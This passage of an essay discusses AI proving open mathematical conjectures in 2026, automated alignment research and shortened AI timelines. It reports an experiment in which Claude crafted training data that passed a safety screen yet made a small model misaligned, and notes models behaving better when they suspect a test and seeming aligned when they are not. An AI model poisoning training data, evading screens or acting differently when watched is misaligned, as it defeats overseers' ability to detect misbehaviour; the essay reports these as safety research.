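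In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that a smooth outside force can drive the speed of a fluid to infinity. A computer has checked the proof. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the fluid's speed can become infinite without any outside force.

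In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the proof was translated into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, a day after it was found. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. People had proved it in three dimensions only the year before. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis.

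At the historical rate, half of conjectures were still open after 117 years. That rate came from mathematicians working without this kind of help, so it is no longer much of a guide to how quickly people will settle an exact mathematical question.

The results also affect estimates that count past effort instead of years. In 88 hours, 10,000 agents do 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 working years at 2,000 hours a year. That is probably more than everyone has spent on agent foundations since 2000. If agents' hours counted the same as people's, a handful of such runs would raise total effort to several times its present level, and success in the next four years would be very likely under the simplest formula.

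But the agents' hours were useful because someone had stated the problem exactly and a computer could reject every wrong proof. Thousands of failed attempts used only computing time, and nobody had to trust the agents. Much of alignment has not been stated that exactly. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asks what "ag​ents" means and whether it is a good abstraction for thinking about AI. He also wonders whether researchers switch too easily between theories of an abstract superintelligence and facts about today's language models. These questions are about which theorem to prove, so a theorem-prover can't answer them.

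Some parts of alignment theory are already exact enough to hand over, or nearly so:

- An AI could try to extend Demski and colleagues' theorem about self-modification beyond changes that affect a single situation.
- It could look for a network that breaks the Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle. Finding one would show within days that the conjecture needs to change, instead of after years of work.
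- Wentworth's natural latents have a mathematical definition, so an AI could work out when they exist and how much error the results tolerate.

AI could also prevent mistakes like the one in the 2004 ranking. Today a researcher who thought stable goals were straightforward could ask an AI to write the proof and would run into Löb's theorem within hours. Quick attempts like this should make people much better at judging which problems are hard.

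Provers don't ensure that people state the right problem. In Yudkowsky's button example from 2013, every agent has a valid reason to trust its successor, and none of them ever presses the button. A prover would confirm each step of the reasoning, but someone still had to notice that the result wasn't what anyone wanted.

AI therefore helps most with solving a stated problem on paper. Such solutions used to take years or decades, so parts of the theory may now advance far faster than any past forecast would suggest. AI helps much less with stating a problem for the first time, or with showing that a real network satisfies a theorem's assumptions. Work on self-modification went on from 2004 to 2013 without an exact statement of the problem, so even a perfect theorem prover would have been of little use for most of that time.

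### AI as an alignment researcher

Most alignment research consists of experiments on models, and AI already does much of that work. According to Leike, by the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, running standard experiments mostly by itself, and reading most of the transcripts. It had also started to pass the team's interview on generating research ideas.

He adds a number that makes this look less dramatic. In an informal poll around November 2025, managers of alignment research at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If a team with 25% fewer people gets as much done with AI as the full team would without it, each person is

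1 / 0.75 ≈ 1.33

times as productive. At 10% the figure is 1.11. So AI was worth at least an extra 11–33% per person, which is useful but a long way from replacing the researchers. The models have improved a lot since then.

Leike thinks automation can go much further wherever researchers can measure progress. They can already score weak-to-strong generalization and the behaviour of finished models, and they can test methods of containing a misaligned model by having other AIs attack those methods. An AI doing research could use measures like these to test thousands of ideas.

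*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude could write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. Claude was allowed to practise against the screen and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly with fiction and role-play. The experiment had a clear score, and Claude found a real weakness in a safety method. The result also showed that an AI researcher with bad intentions could corrupt the next model in ways that such a screen would miss.

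A reader of Leike's essay thought he had overlooked a more ordinary danger. Science is reliable partly because different people make different mistakes and catch each other's. Suppose each of ten independent reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or one in ten million. If the reviewers are ten copies of one model with the same blind spot, it stays close to 20%. The reader added that judgment calls occur throughout the work, even in writing code or choosing what to plot, so nobody can check them all separately. Using models from several companies would help, though those models learned from much the same text.

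This is a strong objection to relying on AI for arguments that people can't check, but it hardly matters for a proof in Lean. Using AI for theory may therefore be safer than using it for experiments that require a lot of interpretation, even though the companies automated the experiments first.

Hubinger agrees that handing alignment research to AI is a very good plan, but he doesn't think it relieves people of the hard parts. They would have to align the AI researcher first, which may require solving some of the hard parts. They would also struggle to judge its work on problems they had never tried themselves. And a company in a race might reach the hard parts with too little time left, however good its AI researcher was.

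Aligning the AI researcher depends on tests that models may recognise as tests. In January, Leike thought this had only a minor effect, because when Anthropic removed some training data that made one model suspicious of tests, the model's behaviour also improved. But in peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, cheated far less after a hint that it was in a benchmark. An OpenAI researcher argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models will "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If so, the curve that makes Leike most hopeful would keep rising even if alignment were not improving.

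### The time available

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on the AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They write that companies are "not on track to align" a superhuman AI researcher.

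In August, the group had reported only slightly shorter timelines and said they felt somewhat more confident (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. They now think it is. If they are right, they expected too little this time, and that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.96², or 0.92, slightly worse than Yudkowsky's on nanotechnology.

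Most of the revision comes from one report by the evaluation group METR on Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This fits the figure of 1.7, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. But METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. For that range, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4.

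Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Some of these use workers' own reports of how much AI helps them or figures Anthropic released, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecast still has a much better basis than the one for 2008, because it starts from outsiders' measurement of something already happening.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. That schedule would leave a little over a year for alignment theory. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that people are losing some of their ways of catching a misbehaving AI.

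AI would speed up alignment research in that year too, but speeding up all the work equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that at the 2025 pace alignment needed 20 years and superintelligence needed five. If AI makes both ten times faster, alignment takes two years and superintelligence six months, so alignment is still 18 months late. Alignment finishes in time only if AI speeds it up at least four times as much as the rest of AI research.

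There are reasons to expect automated researchers to speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on alignment. A developer can tell quickly whether a new training method makes a model better at mathematics or programming, and automated researchers do best when results can be scored this quickly. The exactly stated parts of alignment theory can be scored this way too, but there is no similarly quick test of whether to trust a system smarter than its makers.

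Companies or governments could also change the order by slowing work on capabilities. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down, because progress might outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems. Jurkovic thinks that if a company might otherwise reach an intelligence explosion without solving alignment, it may have to slow down or pause within 6 to 12 months. Companies or governments could slow down without knowing whether alignment is closer to the steam engine or to Apollo, but someone would still have to decide how long to wait.
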